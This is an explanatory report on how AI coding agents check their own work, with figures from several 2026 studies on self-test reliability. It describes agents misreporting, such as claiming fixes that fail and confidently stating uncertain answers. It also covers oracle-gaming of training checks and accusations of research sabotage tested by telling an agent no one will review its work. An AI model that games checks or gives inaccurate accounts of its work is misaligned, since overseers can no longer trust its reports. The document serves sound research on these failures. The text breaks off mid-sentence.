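# Training AI agents to build independent checks on their own claims

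## What is an independent check, and what does an agent need to build one?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, until it stops and writes a message about what it has done. The reader has usually not followed the steps and has to decide how far to believe the message. Before making a claim, an agent can test it by building a *check*, which is anything the agent runs to get outside evidence on whether the claim is true. A check that an agent builds or runs on its own work is a *self-check*. A check is *independent* when its errors are unrelated to the errors in the work being checked. Most research on such checks concerns software, where an agent can run one at any time.

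A check can pass while the claim is false, even if nobody has lied. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sketches an example with a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. Suppose the function averages a shop's sale prices for the day. On a day with no sales, it divides by zero and the program crashes. The owner tells an agent that "the daily average sometimes crashes" and asks it to fix the problem. The agent reads the code, notices that prices stored as text would also cause a crash, and adds a line that converts them to numbers. It then writes a test with the prices 2, 4 and 6, which returns 4 as expected. The agent reports that it has fixed the crash and that its test passes, but the program crashes again on the next day without sales.

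Four things are easy to confuse here. The *work* is the edited function, the *claim* is that the crash is gone, the *check* is the run on 2, 4 and 6, and the *report* is the message to the owner. The test ran and passed, so that half of the report is true. But as Tao and colleagues point out, a passed check shows only that the code satisfies the test's assertions, and this test has none about an empty list. More tests from the same agent may not help, because the agent can repeat the oversight from its repair in all of them.

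Tao and colleagues describe a bug of this kind in an agent's first repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The repair checked an argument's type only if the argument counted as true in Python. An empty list counts as false, so the repair skipped the check for empty lists. A second agent had written a test without seeing the repair. When that test failed, the first agent corrected the condition.

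An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its steps and their results on one task. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a stopping rule. A *candidate* is a complete solution that the agent could submit, right or wrong. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places the candidate at the earliest point in the trajectory where someone could sensibly grade the result. This separates checking a solution from the exploration that produces one.

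In research, the grade comes from a *hidden grader*, an official evaluation that the agent does not see. For bug fixes, it typically runs some tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. Researchers often also have a *reference repair*, the known correct fix, which they withhold from the agent. The shop's owner has neither and must wait until the next quiet day to find out whether the fix works.

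### The main kinds of check

The averaging function is simple enough to illustrate most of the checks an agent can build, and what it needs to build them.

| Kind of check | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test with an expected value | The average of 2, 4 and 6 should be 4 | An answer from somewhere other than the code |
| Reproduction of the bug | An empty list crashes the old code but not the new code | The old code and the input that sets off the bug |
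| Comparison with a trusted reference | The function and a standard statistics library agree on a thousand random lists | A second implementation that deserves the trust |
| Property that must hold for every input | The average never lies below the lowest price or above the highest | A rule that follows from the meaning of the task |
| Rerun from raw data | A fresh calculation from the till records gives the figure in the monthly report | The records, and a new route through them |
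| Machine-checked proof | A proof assistant confirms that for every non-empty list, the result times the number of prices equals their sum | A formal statement of the claim |

The reproduction has an advantage over the plain test because the agent has seen it fail. A test that has only ever passed may be unable to fail. But failing on the old code is not enough, because a test can fail there for a reason unrelated to the bug, such as an irrelevant expectation. So when Tao and colleagues grade an agent's test, they also run it on the reference repair and require it to pass.

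Properties are useful when nobody knows the right answer. For example, shuffling ten thousand prices should not change their average. Testers call this *metamorphic testing*. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether it does. But many wrong programs also have the property. A function that returns the lowest price instead of the average passes the shuffling test and stays within the bounds in the table.

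A proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, but it establishes only the statement that was proved. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. The proof in the table is about non-empty lists, so an agent could complete it correctly and the shop's program would still crash on an empty list.

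### The oracle problem

Each of these checks needs a source for at least part of the right answer. Software testers call this source an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. Howden later defined an oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", a definition reproduced on the testing site DevelopSense. It could be a table, a value worked out by hand, a simulation, or an informal description of what the program should do. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Generating the inputs is comparatively easy, since a computer can produce a million lists of prices overnight, but somebody still has to know what the program should do with them.

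The average of an empty list is mathematically undefined. Python's statistics module raises an error, which is reasonable for a library but a poor choice for a shop that wants its daily summary to print. Returning zero would let the summary print, but it would lower the monthly average if another part of the program averages the daily figures. A blank might be best. The right choice depends on what the owner wants and how the rest of the program uses the number, so an agent has to learn this from the bug report, the documentation or the surrounding code, or else ask.

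Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the information comes from. It can come from a formal specification or, if there isn't one, a tester can derive an oracle from documentation or an earlier version of the program. Some faults, such as crashes, are obvious enough to need no specification. When none of these sources is available, a person has to supply the information. The owner's complaint is about an obvious fault. It establishes that crashing is wrong but not what the correct behavior is, so a test that checks only for crashes would accept the zero.

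A test gives no evidence that new code is correct if its expected value was copied from that code's own output. The test will pass whether or not the code is right, though it can later help catch accidental changes.

### When checking is easier than solving

An agent has a better chance of noticing its own mistakes when checking a result takes less skill than producing it. For some problems it takes far less. An equation may be hard to solve, for example, but substituting the solution back into it is routine. Computer scientists at Berkeley built a research programme on this idea in the late 1980s. In their 1988 grant abstract (archived by Grantome), they proposed establishing that a program's output is correct on the few inputs somebody cares about, instead of proving the program correct on all inputs. The standard reference is *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan,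 1995).

*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Manuel Blum's definition of a checker as a second program that takes one input and may call the program under test as a subroutine, on that input and on others. If the program is right on every input, the checker must answer "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, where the user picks the confidence level k. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must answer "buggy" with at least that probability. At k = 10, the chance of a mistake is below one in a thousand. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on another, the checker may give either answer.

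As it stands, the definition can be met by writing a correct program for the same problem and comparing the answers. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Their checker tests programs that compute the remainder when a^b is divided by m, a calculation central to RSA encryption. It uses the rule that a^b times a^f equals a^(b+f). The checker first tests that the program is right for most exponents, then picks a random f and checks whether the program's answers for b, f and b + f fit the rule. If the answer for b is wrong, they usually won't. For an exponent of about a thousand binary digits, direct calculation takes on the order of a thousand multiplications and the checker on the order of ten, ignoring constant factors.

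In one variant, the program returns evidence along with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A bare "yes" or "no" is hard to trust, but if a "yes" comes with the colouring, the user can confirm it in one pass over the lines. For a "no", the program can return a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since colours that alternate around such a loop must clash where it closes. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop.

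This is the most hopeful precedent for agents, but it applies to fewer cases than it might seem to, because in all these examples somebody has already stated exactly what counts as a right answer. Bug reports rarely specify this. Testing the average of an empty list takes one line of code and is easier than most repairs, but the agent in the shop didn't think of the empty list.

### False acceptance, false rejection and mutants

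A check can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is passing work that is wrong, as the test with 2, 4 and 6 did. *False rejection* is failing work that is right, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message when the owner never cared about the wording. Gupta and Joshi write the false acceptance rate as the probability of a pass given that the work is wrong, and the false rejection rate as the probability of a failure given that the work is right. The false acceptance rate is therefore different from the share of passed work that is wrong, which also depends on how much of the work was wrong to begin with. Luo and colleagues add a third outcome, in which the check itself breaks or times out and gives no information about the work.

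Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, and they note that in general no oracle can be both. Most everyday checks come closer to one than the other. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes them as tests of necessary conditions, where failing is evidence of an error but passing shows only that the check detected none of the failures it looks for. This holds as long as the condition is in fact necessary, which it is not in the error-message test.

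One way to find out whether a test would catch a fault is to plant one. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with a deliberate fault in it. For example, one mutant divides the sum of the prices by one less than their number. It gives the average of 2, 4 and 6 as 6 instead of 4, so the agent's test catches it. Another mutant is a correct version of the function with the lines that handle empty lists deleted. This mutant passes the agent's test, which shows that the test doesn't check empty lists. But the agent in the shop couldn't have made this second mutant, because it had only its own repair to mutate, and that repair had no lines about empty lists to delete. Mutants made from a candidate are good at showing that a test ignores existing code, but much worse at showing that code is missing.

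### Learning from automatic rewards

Checks also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards takes its scores from a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker rather than from people or a model of their preferences. These rewards tend to be less noisy than human preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but successes may be rare and the score usually measures quality narrowly.

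*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common training method called group-relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and the *advantage* of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

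Errors in the check shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong attempts, which training relies on. Suppose a check accepts 30% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones. Right attempts then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. In general, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, provided that the errors depend only on whether the attempt is right. A model can break that condition by learning what triggers false acceptances, because training reinforces whatever the check accepts. Here, *oracle-gaming* means getting a check to pass, or earning reward for a check, without making the claim true or the check informative.

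### Disposition and ability

Training might change an agent's *disposition* to check its work, which is how often it does so unprompted, or its *ability*, which is how well it can check when asked. Either can change without the other. A researcher can observe the disposition by setting a task without mentioning tests and reading the trajectory. To measure the ability, the researcher asks for a test and runs it on candidates already known to be right or wrong. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction between whether an agent starts a check and whether the check's result is reliable. If the scaffold's prompt demands a test before every submission, every agent will appear to have the disposition, including those that would not test unprompted.

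The difference affects how to fix a failure. An agent that writes good tests but seldom bothers to may only need a sentence in its instructions telling it to test. Giving the same instruction to an agent that writes bad tests produces more bad tests and perhaps more confident reports. The agent in the shop doesn't fit neatly into either group. It wrote a test without being told to, and it could surely have written one for an empty list if the owner had asked. But it didn't look for the input most likely to prove it wrong, and an instruction to "write tests" would not have changed that.

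## How often do agents check their work, and how do models differ?

An agent shows its tendency to check its work when checking is optional. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed the trajectories of six models in a setting close to this. The models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from twelve open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with a snapshot of the project's code and a hidden grader. The models used mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that provides a command line and little else, with no testing tool or compulsory testing step. Its standard prompt advises the model to "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust", but the model can ignore this.

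Chen and colleagues counted the tasks in which an agent wrote at least one new file with a test-style name, such as `test_average.py`.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Test files per task that had any | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 5.2 | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4% | 3.6 | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 89.2% | 3.8 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 3.5 | 74.4% |
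| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 2.1 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 1.0 | 71.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file in 415 of 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote one in only 3 of the 500 and still solved nearly as many tasks. The three models that most often wrote tests solved the fewest tasks. This doesn't mean that tests hurt, because the models differ in many other ways and the weaker ones may need more attempts at everything.

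Comparing tasks within one model removes some of that problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 84.4% of the tasks it solved and 78.9% of those it failed. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the two figures are almost equal. Agents that wrote tests ran them about 6.5 times per failed task and 4.9 times per solved task, probably because hard bugs keep agents working longer. If so, task difficulty could hide a real benefit from testing, and we can't tell from ordinary trajectories whether tests help.

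### What the test files contain

A test file written by an agent may print values without checking them. Chen and colleagues distinguished these printed values from *assertions*, which raise an error when a condition is false. For the shop's averaging function, `assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4` is an assertion, while `print(average([2, 4, 6]))` displays 4 and leaves the agent to decide whether that is right. In the five models that wrote tests regularly, printed values outnumbered assertions by between three and nine to one. On solved tasks with tests, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about five assertions and 25 printed values.

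When a test prints a value, the only check on that value is the model's own judgement as it reads the output. Printing is often reasonable, because an agent that doesn't yet understand a bug learns more from seeing a value than from a bare failure. Most of the prints did show returned values, intermediate results or the contents of objects. But a script made only of prints normally finishes without an error whether the numbers are right or wrong, so a later reader learns very little from seeing that the "tests" ran successfully. About 80% of the test runs finished without an error.

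The assertions varied in strength too. Depending on the model, 35% to 43% compared a result with an exact value, and 34% to 41% checked a looser property, such as whether an object had a certain attribute. Another 15% to 20% checked only that something existed or had the right type. Almost any wrong version of the averaging function would pass a check that its result exists. Only 3% to 8% stated a range, a relation between values or an expected exception. The rule that an average lies between the lowest and highest price belongs in this group. Chen and colleagues suggest that such checks may be harder to specify and less common in the code that models imitate.

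Agents also differed in when they wrote tests. On average, they created the first test file about 40% of the way through a trajectory and the last about 80% of the way through. MiniMax M2 spread its test writing over half of the trajectory, which looks like debugging along the way. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of its tests in a short burst just past the middle, which looks more like a separate checking phase.

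### Changing the habit with a prompt

To find out how much the tests helped, Chen and colleagues reran all 500 tasks with edited prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable new test file. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they deleted the advice about edge cases and told them not to write new test files or scripts.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Model calls | Input tokens |
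|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 3 → 324 | 359 → 359 | +5.5% | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 308 → 487 | 371 → 366 | −2.8% | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 487 → 148 | 317 → 304 | −35.4% | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 446 → 74 | 300 → 291 | −24.5% | −32.9% |

The instructions changed test writing as intended in 37% of tasks for Gemini 3 Pro, 64% for GPT-5.2, 68% for Kimi and 75% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 still wrote no tests in about a third of the tasks when told to write them, and Kimi still wrote tests in 148 tasks when told not to. None of the four models had a statistically significant change in the number of tasks solved.

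Between GPT-5.2's two runs, 27 tasks went from failed to solved and 27 went from solved to failed. The outcome changed in 11% of the tasks where a test file appeared, and in 10% of the tasks where the agent wrote no test in either run. Most of these changes are probably chance variation that any rerun would produce.

Testing could still improve these models' results by a few percentage points, and an experiment of this size would often miss such an effect. Both models that wrote fewer tests also solved slightly fewer tasks. Kimi's solve rate fell by 2.6 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published counts, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 1.3. DeepSeek solved a net 20 fewer tasks among the 376 where it no longer wrote test files, and a net 11 more among the other 124.

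Chen and colleagues also looked for kinds of issue where tests matter more. They found eight issues that at least one model solved only after gaining a test and at least one other model failed only after losing one. Most were small or medium-sized bugs with an explicit way to reproduce them, and many required the agent to work out the precise expected behaviour. That fits the idea that a test is most useful when the agent has a good oracle. But eight issues is a small sample, and issues that a model can barely solve tend to change outcome on any rerun.

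The effects on cost are much clearer. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens when told to test and solved no more tasks. Kimi's input tokens fell by half, which reduced the number per solved task from about 1.05 million to 0.56 million. Someone paying for thousands of routine fixes might accept a loss of two or three points for that saving. Gemini 3 Pro's small changes in cost could be noise.

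The experiment has two limitations as evidence about checking in general. It changed whether agents wrote test files, but an agent without one can still run the project's existing tests or try the function in a one-line command. It also measured only whether the hidden grader accepted the final code. A check can be useful without changing the code if a failure leads the agent to report that the bug is still there. Chen and colleagues did not compare the agents' final messages with the grades, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the tests made those messages more accurate.

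The benchmark may also understate the value of tests. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's February 2026 argument that contamination and design flaws have made SWE-bench Verified scores hard to interpret. A model that saw the correct fix in training has less need for a test, but Chen and colleagues did not examine whether this happened.

### Why the reported rates disagree

Luo, Wei and colleagues report a checking rate of 99.5% for ten terminal agents, while Chen and colleagues report 0.6% for GPT-5.2. These rates measure different things. Luo, Wei and colleagues counted any outside evidence that an agent gathered about its candidate, while Chen and colleagues counted new files with certain names. Things the agent in the shop might do after editing the averaging function illustrate the difference.

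| What the agent does | New test file? | Outside evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes `test_average.py` and runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Tries an empty list in a one-line command | No | Yes |
| Runs the project's existing tests | No | Yes |
| Writes `check_fix.py` and runs it | No | Yes |
| Prints the daily summary for a day without sales | No | Yes |
| Rereads the edited code | No | No |

An agent could do everything in the table except the first row and still score zero on the count of test files. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents often write a short script on the command line, read its output, discard the script, and then write nearly the same one again when they need the information later. These scripts leave no file behind, so they aren't included in the count.

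So both figures can be right, but GPT-5.2 may still have checked less overall than the other models. It made about 20 calls per task, while Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi and DeepSeek made between 40 and 47, so it had fewer chances to run checks. To find out, someone would have to count every check in its trajectories, including the one-line commands.

The results differ again under a stricter definition of checking. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build a small task-management service in TypeScript from a written specification. Each model made 15 attempts, starting from an empty folder. Canedo recorded how often the agent ran the compiler, which catches errors such as mismatched types, and whether it ever ran the demo script for the finished program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10.

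| Model | Attempts in which the agent ran the demo | Compiler runs per attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 5.1 | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 8.6 | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 4.1 | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 4.7 | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.7 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2.1 | 6.35 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash never checked its work if only demo runs count, but it ran the compiler about twice per attempt. The compiler's output is also outside evidence, though it is weak here because a program can compile and still give the wrong answer on every request.

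Canedo proposes the demo rate as an objective sign of a model's capability. The table supports this only loosely. Sonnet 4.6 is first in both columns, but Haiku 4.5 ran its demo more often than GPT-5 and scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran its demo, yet scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had 15 attempts, so the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, eight attempts against six, could easily be chance.

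Claude models check more than OpenAI's and Google's in both studies, but the order of OpenAI and Google reverses. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote far more test files than GPT-5.2, while in the other, GPT-5 ran its demo more often than either Gemini model. The studies used different tasks, scaffolds, prompts and model versions, so their rates can't be combined into one ranking. Even where Chen and colleagues kept the scaffold and the standard prompt fixed, the models still differed in size, training data and rewards. Their comparison therefore shows that the habit of checking varies a great deal between trained models, but it doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

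### The same models in different scaffolds

The scaffold alone can change how often a model runs tests. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared two scaffolds using the same models, tasks and prompts. Test runs made up about half of all tool calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 22% in a scaffold called PI.DEV. Success rates were similar. Someone who compared one model in Claude Code with another in PI.DEV could mistake this effect for a difference between the models.

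These test runs differ from the ones in Chen's study because the tasks came with visible tests and the prompt gave the command for running them, so the agents were repeating a check that somebody else had built. Claude Code also cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task, but it sent a much longer fixed prompt and took more turns, so the extra testing can explain only part of the higher cost.

The way an agent edits files also affects how much it appears to check its work. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* found near-duplicate scripts in 51% to 68% of tasks when agents edited through the command line, and in 21% of tasks in Claude Code, which has built-in editing tools. Some of these scripts were checks and others made edits, so counting scripts would exaggerate the difference in checking.

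Weinberger and Hozez also varied the wording of the instructions. When the prompt demanded unusually strong certainty, all six open-weight models in that experiment rechecked facts they had already settled. They typically made one or two more tool calls after the tests had passed, and in the most extreme case an agent reran a passing test suite six times. Success rates did not improve, though they had little room to, since the agents already solved more than 95% of the tasks. Even on harder tasks, rerunning an unchanged test on unchanged code would seldom reveal anything new.

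Weinberger and Hozez tried a prompt that told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. On well-specified tasks, the agents diagnosed and tested as carefully as they did with the ordinary prompt. On a task with an ambiguous specification, three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of the five runs with the ordinary prompt. The agents that failed had skipped the search for an oracle and had not read a requirements file in the project. Running the visible tests more often would not have made up for this.

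### Newer models

The six models in Chen's study date from 2025. For later models, much of the public evidence comes from developers' own reports, which more often describe failures to check than give their frequency. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8 included examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), one recurring failure was skipping a check that would have taken little effort.

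Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the next model in the line, has separate sections on lazy investigation, overconfidence and the uncritical reporting of flawed results. Anthropic reports finding a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". A check might have caught some of these before the model answered, but the rate of overconfidence doesn't measure how often the model checks its work, because a model can also be overconfident after running a poor test.

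Opus 5 can also check its work too much. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that unproductive self-verification and a tendency to over-engineer held the model back on biology tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that this is a real limit on what the model can do, because a competent user would step in or give better instructions. That is a fair objection to using the result as a measure of danger, but it matters less for what an agent does unsupervised.

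LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* describes two attempts by the model at the same gene-counting task. In both, the model identified the flaw in the data that made the task difficult. In one, it compared several statistical methods, reported the number of genes on which most of them agreed, and passed after 24 minutes. In the other, it spent 103 minutes on further sensitivity tests and validation and gave a wrong answer. The second attempt shows that an agent can correctly diagnose a problem and check its work at length without finding its mistake, though two attempts can't show that the extra checking caused the error.

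The only pair of rates for newer models comes from a second-hand account by Data Science Dojo. In a task where models kept notes for later questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly verified 7% to 33% of its answers, and Claude Fable 5 reached 73% in its strongest runs. These rates suggest that newer models may verify more, but they compare one model's best runs with the other's whole range, so the increase in typical runs could be quite different.

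### What the agent knows about its reader

In late November 2026, posts on X accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research, and one reached 1.2 million views. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, Du (2026) tested a simpler question by keeping the model and the task fixed and changing only what the prompt said about how the code would be used. One version said the code would become training data for a new model. Another added that no human would review it. A later version said a senior engineer would review every line and sign off by name.

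*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) summarises the enlarged study of 855 sessions, in which the main task was to make part of a neural network run faster on a graphics processor without changing its results. Roughly nine in ten solutions passed under every framing of the prompt. When the prompt said that the code was training data and that nobody would review it, sessions ran 25% longer and took 22% more turns than with the plain prompt. When the prompt promised a named reviewer, sessions ran slightly shorter than with the plain prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both of these prompts mentioned training data, so what they said about review may account for much of the gap between them.

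In an earlier, smaller run with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate without review was 25% lower than with the plain prompt. That difference shrank and became inconclusive in the enlarged study, which had a 60-minute limit. Zafar notes that the shorter limit had affected some framings more than others. In a separate task, Claude Code had to find a planted bug in a program that trains a small language model, and it fixed the bug in all 162 sessions. In the first version of the study, the average number of turns on that task rose from 4.8 to 5.7 with the framing, while the time stayed about the same.

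Du suggests extra checking as one possible reason for the longer sessions but does not establish the cause. If so, the agent was more careful when it expected nobody to look, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the accusations. But failed attempts, rereading and hesitation also add turns and minutes. To determine whether the agent checked more, someone would have to classify what it did in each turn.

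## How is self-checking measured, and how much does a passed check show?

Luo and colleagues classified agents' steps in this way and also graded the work as it stood when the agent first checked it. The grade is needed because the trajectory can look the same whether the check passed correct work or missed an error.

Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times, which left 2,669 trajectories after one was lost. Agents do these tasks at a command line in a closed environment. The tasks range from assembling proteins for synthesis to fixing security vulnerabilities, according to Harbor, which hosts the benchmark.

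### From a trajectory to a set of rates

The method has four steps:

1. Three language models act as judges. They read the trajectory and mark the command after which a complete candidate first exists, even if the agent later calls it a draft.
2. The judges classify the agent's first round of checks on that candidate, up to the first repair. The round either turns up an error, turns up only favourable evidence, or breaks and gives no evidence.
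3. The researchers start a fresh copy of the environment, repeat the agent's commands up to the marked point, and run the hidden grader on the result.
4. They compare the grade with the outcome of the agent's checks.

In the shop, the first candidate is the function with the new line that converts text to numbers. The method would count the test it passed as a missed error.

In a more successful example from Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in the proof assistant Coq. The full proof it wrote failed the hidden grader on replay. The agent's first check was to compile this proof, and the compiler reported an error. The agent replaced the faulty step, compiled again without errors and stopped. Its final version passed the grader.

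Each rate below is a conditional probability, averaged over the ten models.

| Rate | Definition | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | P(the agent checks, given a complete candidate) | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Error detection | P(the check signals an error, given a wrong candidate) | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Precision of error signals | P(the candidate is wrong, given an error signal) | 92.65% | 85–99% |
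| Correct passes | P(the check passes, given a right candidate) | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Reliability of a pass | P(the candidate is right, given a pass) | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Repair success | P(the final work is right, given a wrong candidate and an error signal) | 49.36% | 24–76% |

These agents almost always checked their candidates, and when a check signalled an error, there nearly always was one. But the first round of checks missed almost four in ten wrong candidates, and only about half of the candidates that passed were right. A pass was still some evidence that a candidate was right, since only 32% of all first candidates were.

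The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong candidates detected | Right candidates passed | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 92% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 90% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 93% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 93% | 30% | 24% | 27% |

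Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, detected a larger share of its wrong candidates than the three strong models did. A weak model makes more blatant mistakes, such as a program that crashes at once, and almost any check catches those, so the higher share probably doesn't mean that it wrote better tests. Its passes were still by far the least reliable, because nearly nine in ten of its candidates were wrong.

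Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters. The correlation may also just reflect general skill, since a model that can solve a task at the first attempt is more likely to fix a failed one.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose GPT-5.5 produces 100 candidates. About 49 are right, and 92% of these, or 45, pass the agent's check. About half of the 51 wrong ones, or roughly 25, also pass. So about 70 candidates pass, and 64% of those are right.

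Now suppose the tasks are easier, so that 90 of the 100 candidates are right, and the checks are as good as before. About 83 right candidates and 5 wrong ones pass, so 94% of the candidates that pass are right.

In general, if *a* is the share of candidates that are right, *s* the share of right ones that pass and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass, then

P(right, given a pass) = *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

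The check's contribution is easier to see in odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by *s*/*f*, whatever the starting accuracy. For GPT-5.5, this factor is 0.92/0.5, or about 1.8, so a pass raises odds of about 1 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

When most work is right, the share of passes that are right is a poor measure of how good the check is. At 90% starting accuracy, 90% of passes are right with a check that passes everything, 91% with one that misses 80% of errors, and 94% with one that misses half. The last check is much better, but someone who looked only at the passes would need a lot of data to notice. The assumption that the check stays equally good is also generous, because the errors that remain in a stronger model's work are likely to be harder to catch.

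Error signals, by contrast, become less reliable. With GPT-5.5's rates and 90% starting accuracy, the check would flag 5 wrong candidates and about 7 right ones, so an error signal would be correct only about 41% of the time, instead of 87%. An agent that changed its code after every failed check would then change right code more often than wrong code. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models that look for false citations. When false citations are rare, a flag is worth much less, and paying for the model makes sense mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the flags.

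### The last check before submission

Luo and colleagues studied an agent's first check of its first candidate, but users see the work only after the last check. Two newer benchmarks measure results at that stage.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, tested whether agents can keep extending a software feature they wrote themselves. They recovered 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, and divided them into 263 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds a command that starts a run and also waits for it to finish, and the third lets runs take files as input. For each stage, the agent receives a requirements document and a list of the exact names and formats to use. Hidden tests check the new behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept only tests that failed on the developers' code before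 the stage and passed on it afterwards.

The agent works in one continuous session and isn't told whether it passed a stage. Each new stage starts from the code as the agent left it. The ten agents tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed the tests for the whole feature.

About 74% of stages ended with the agent's own last test passing. Of those, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing self-test and 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were nearly the same, at 68.6% after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. Mixing easy and hard stages could explain some of this, but when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the gap was still only five points.

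When the agent had failed the previous stage, a passing self-test was right 24.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-tests are least reliable after a failure. Passing self-tests were right less often there, but the agent's overall accuracy was also much lower, with only 22.6% of all stages that followed a failure meeting the hidden tests. After a passed stage, 71.3% of stages with a passing self-test met the hidden tests, compared with 70.2% of all stages. In both situations, stages with a passing self-test were correct only one or two percentage points more often than stages overall.

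The agent usually can't make this adjustment because it doesn't know that the earlier stage failed. It missed the earlier error in 94.9% of stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

High starting accuracy also occurs in practice. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request arrived in a fresh conversation, with nothing to indicate that it was part of a chain. Of 55,487 submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for their request. Among submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed. A pass was therefore right almost 92% of the time, but almost entirely because 91.4% of all submissions were right.

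The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows the factor by which a passed check raises the odds that the work is right.

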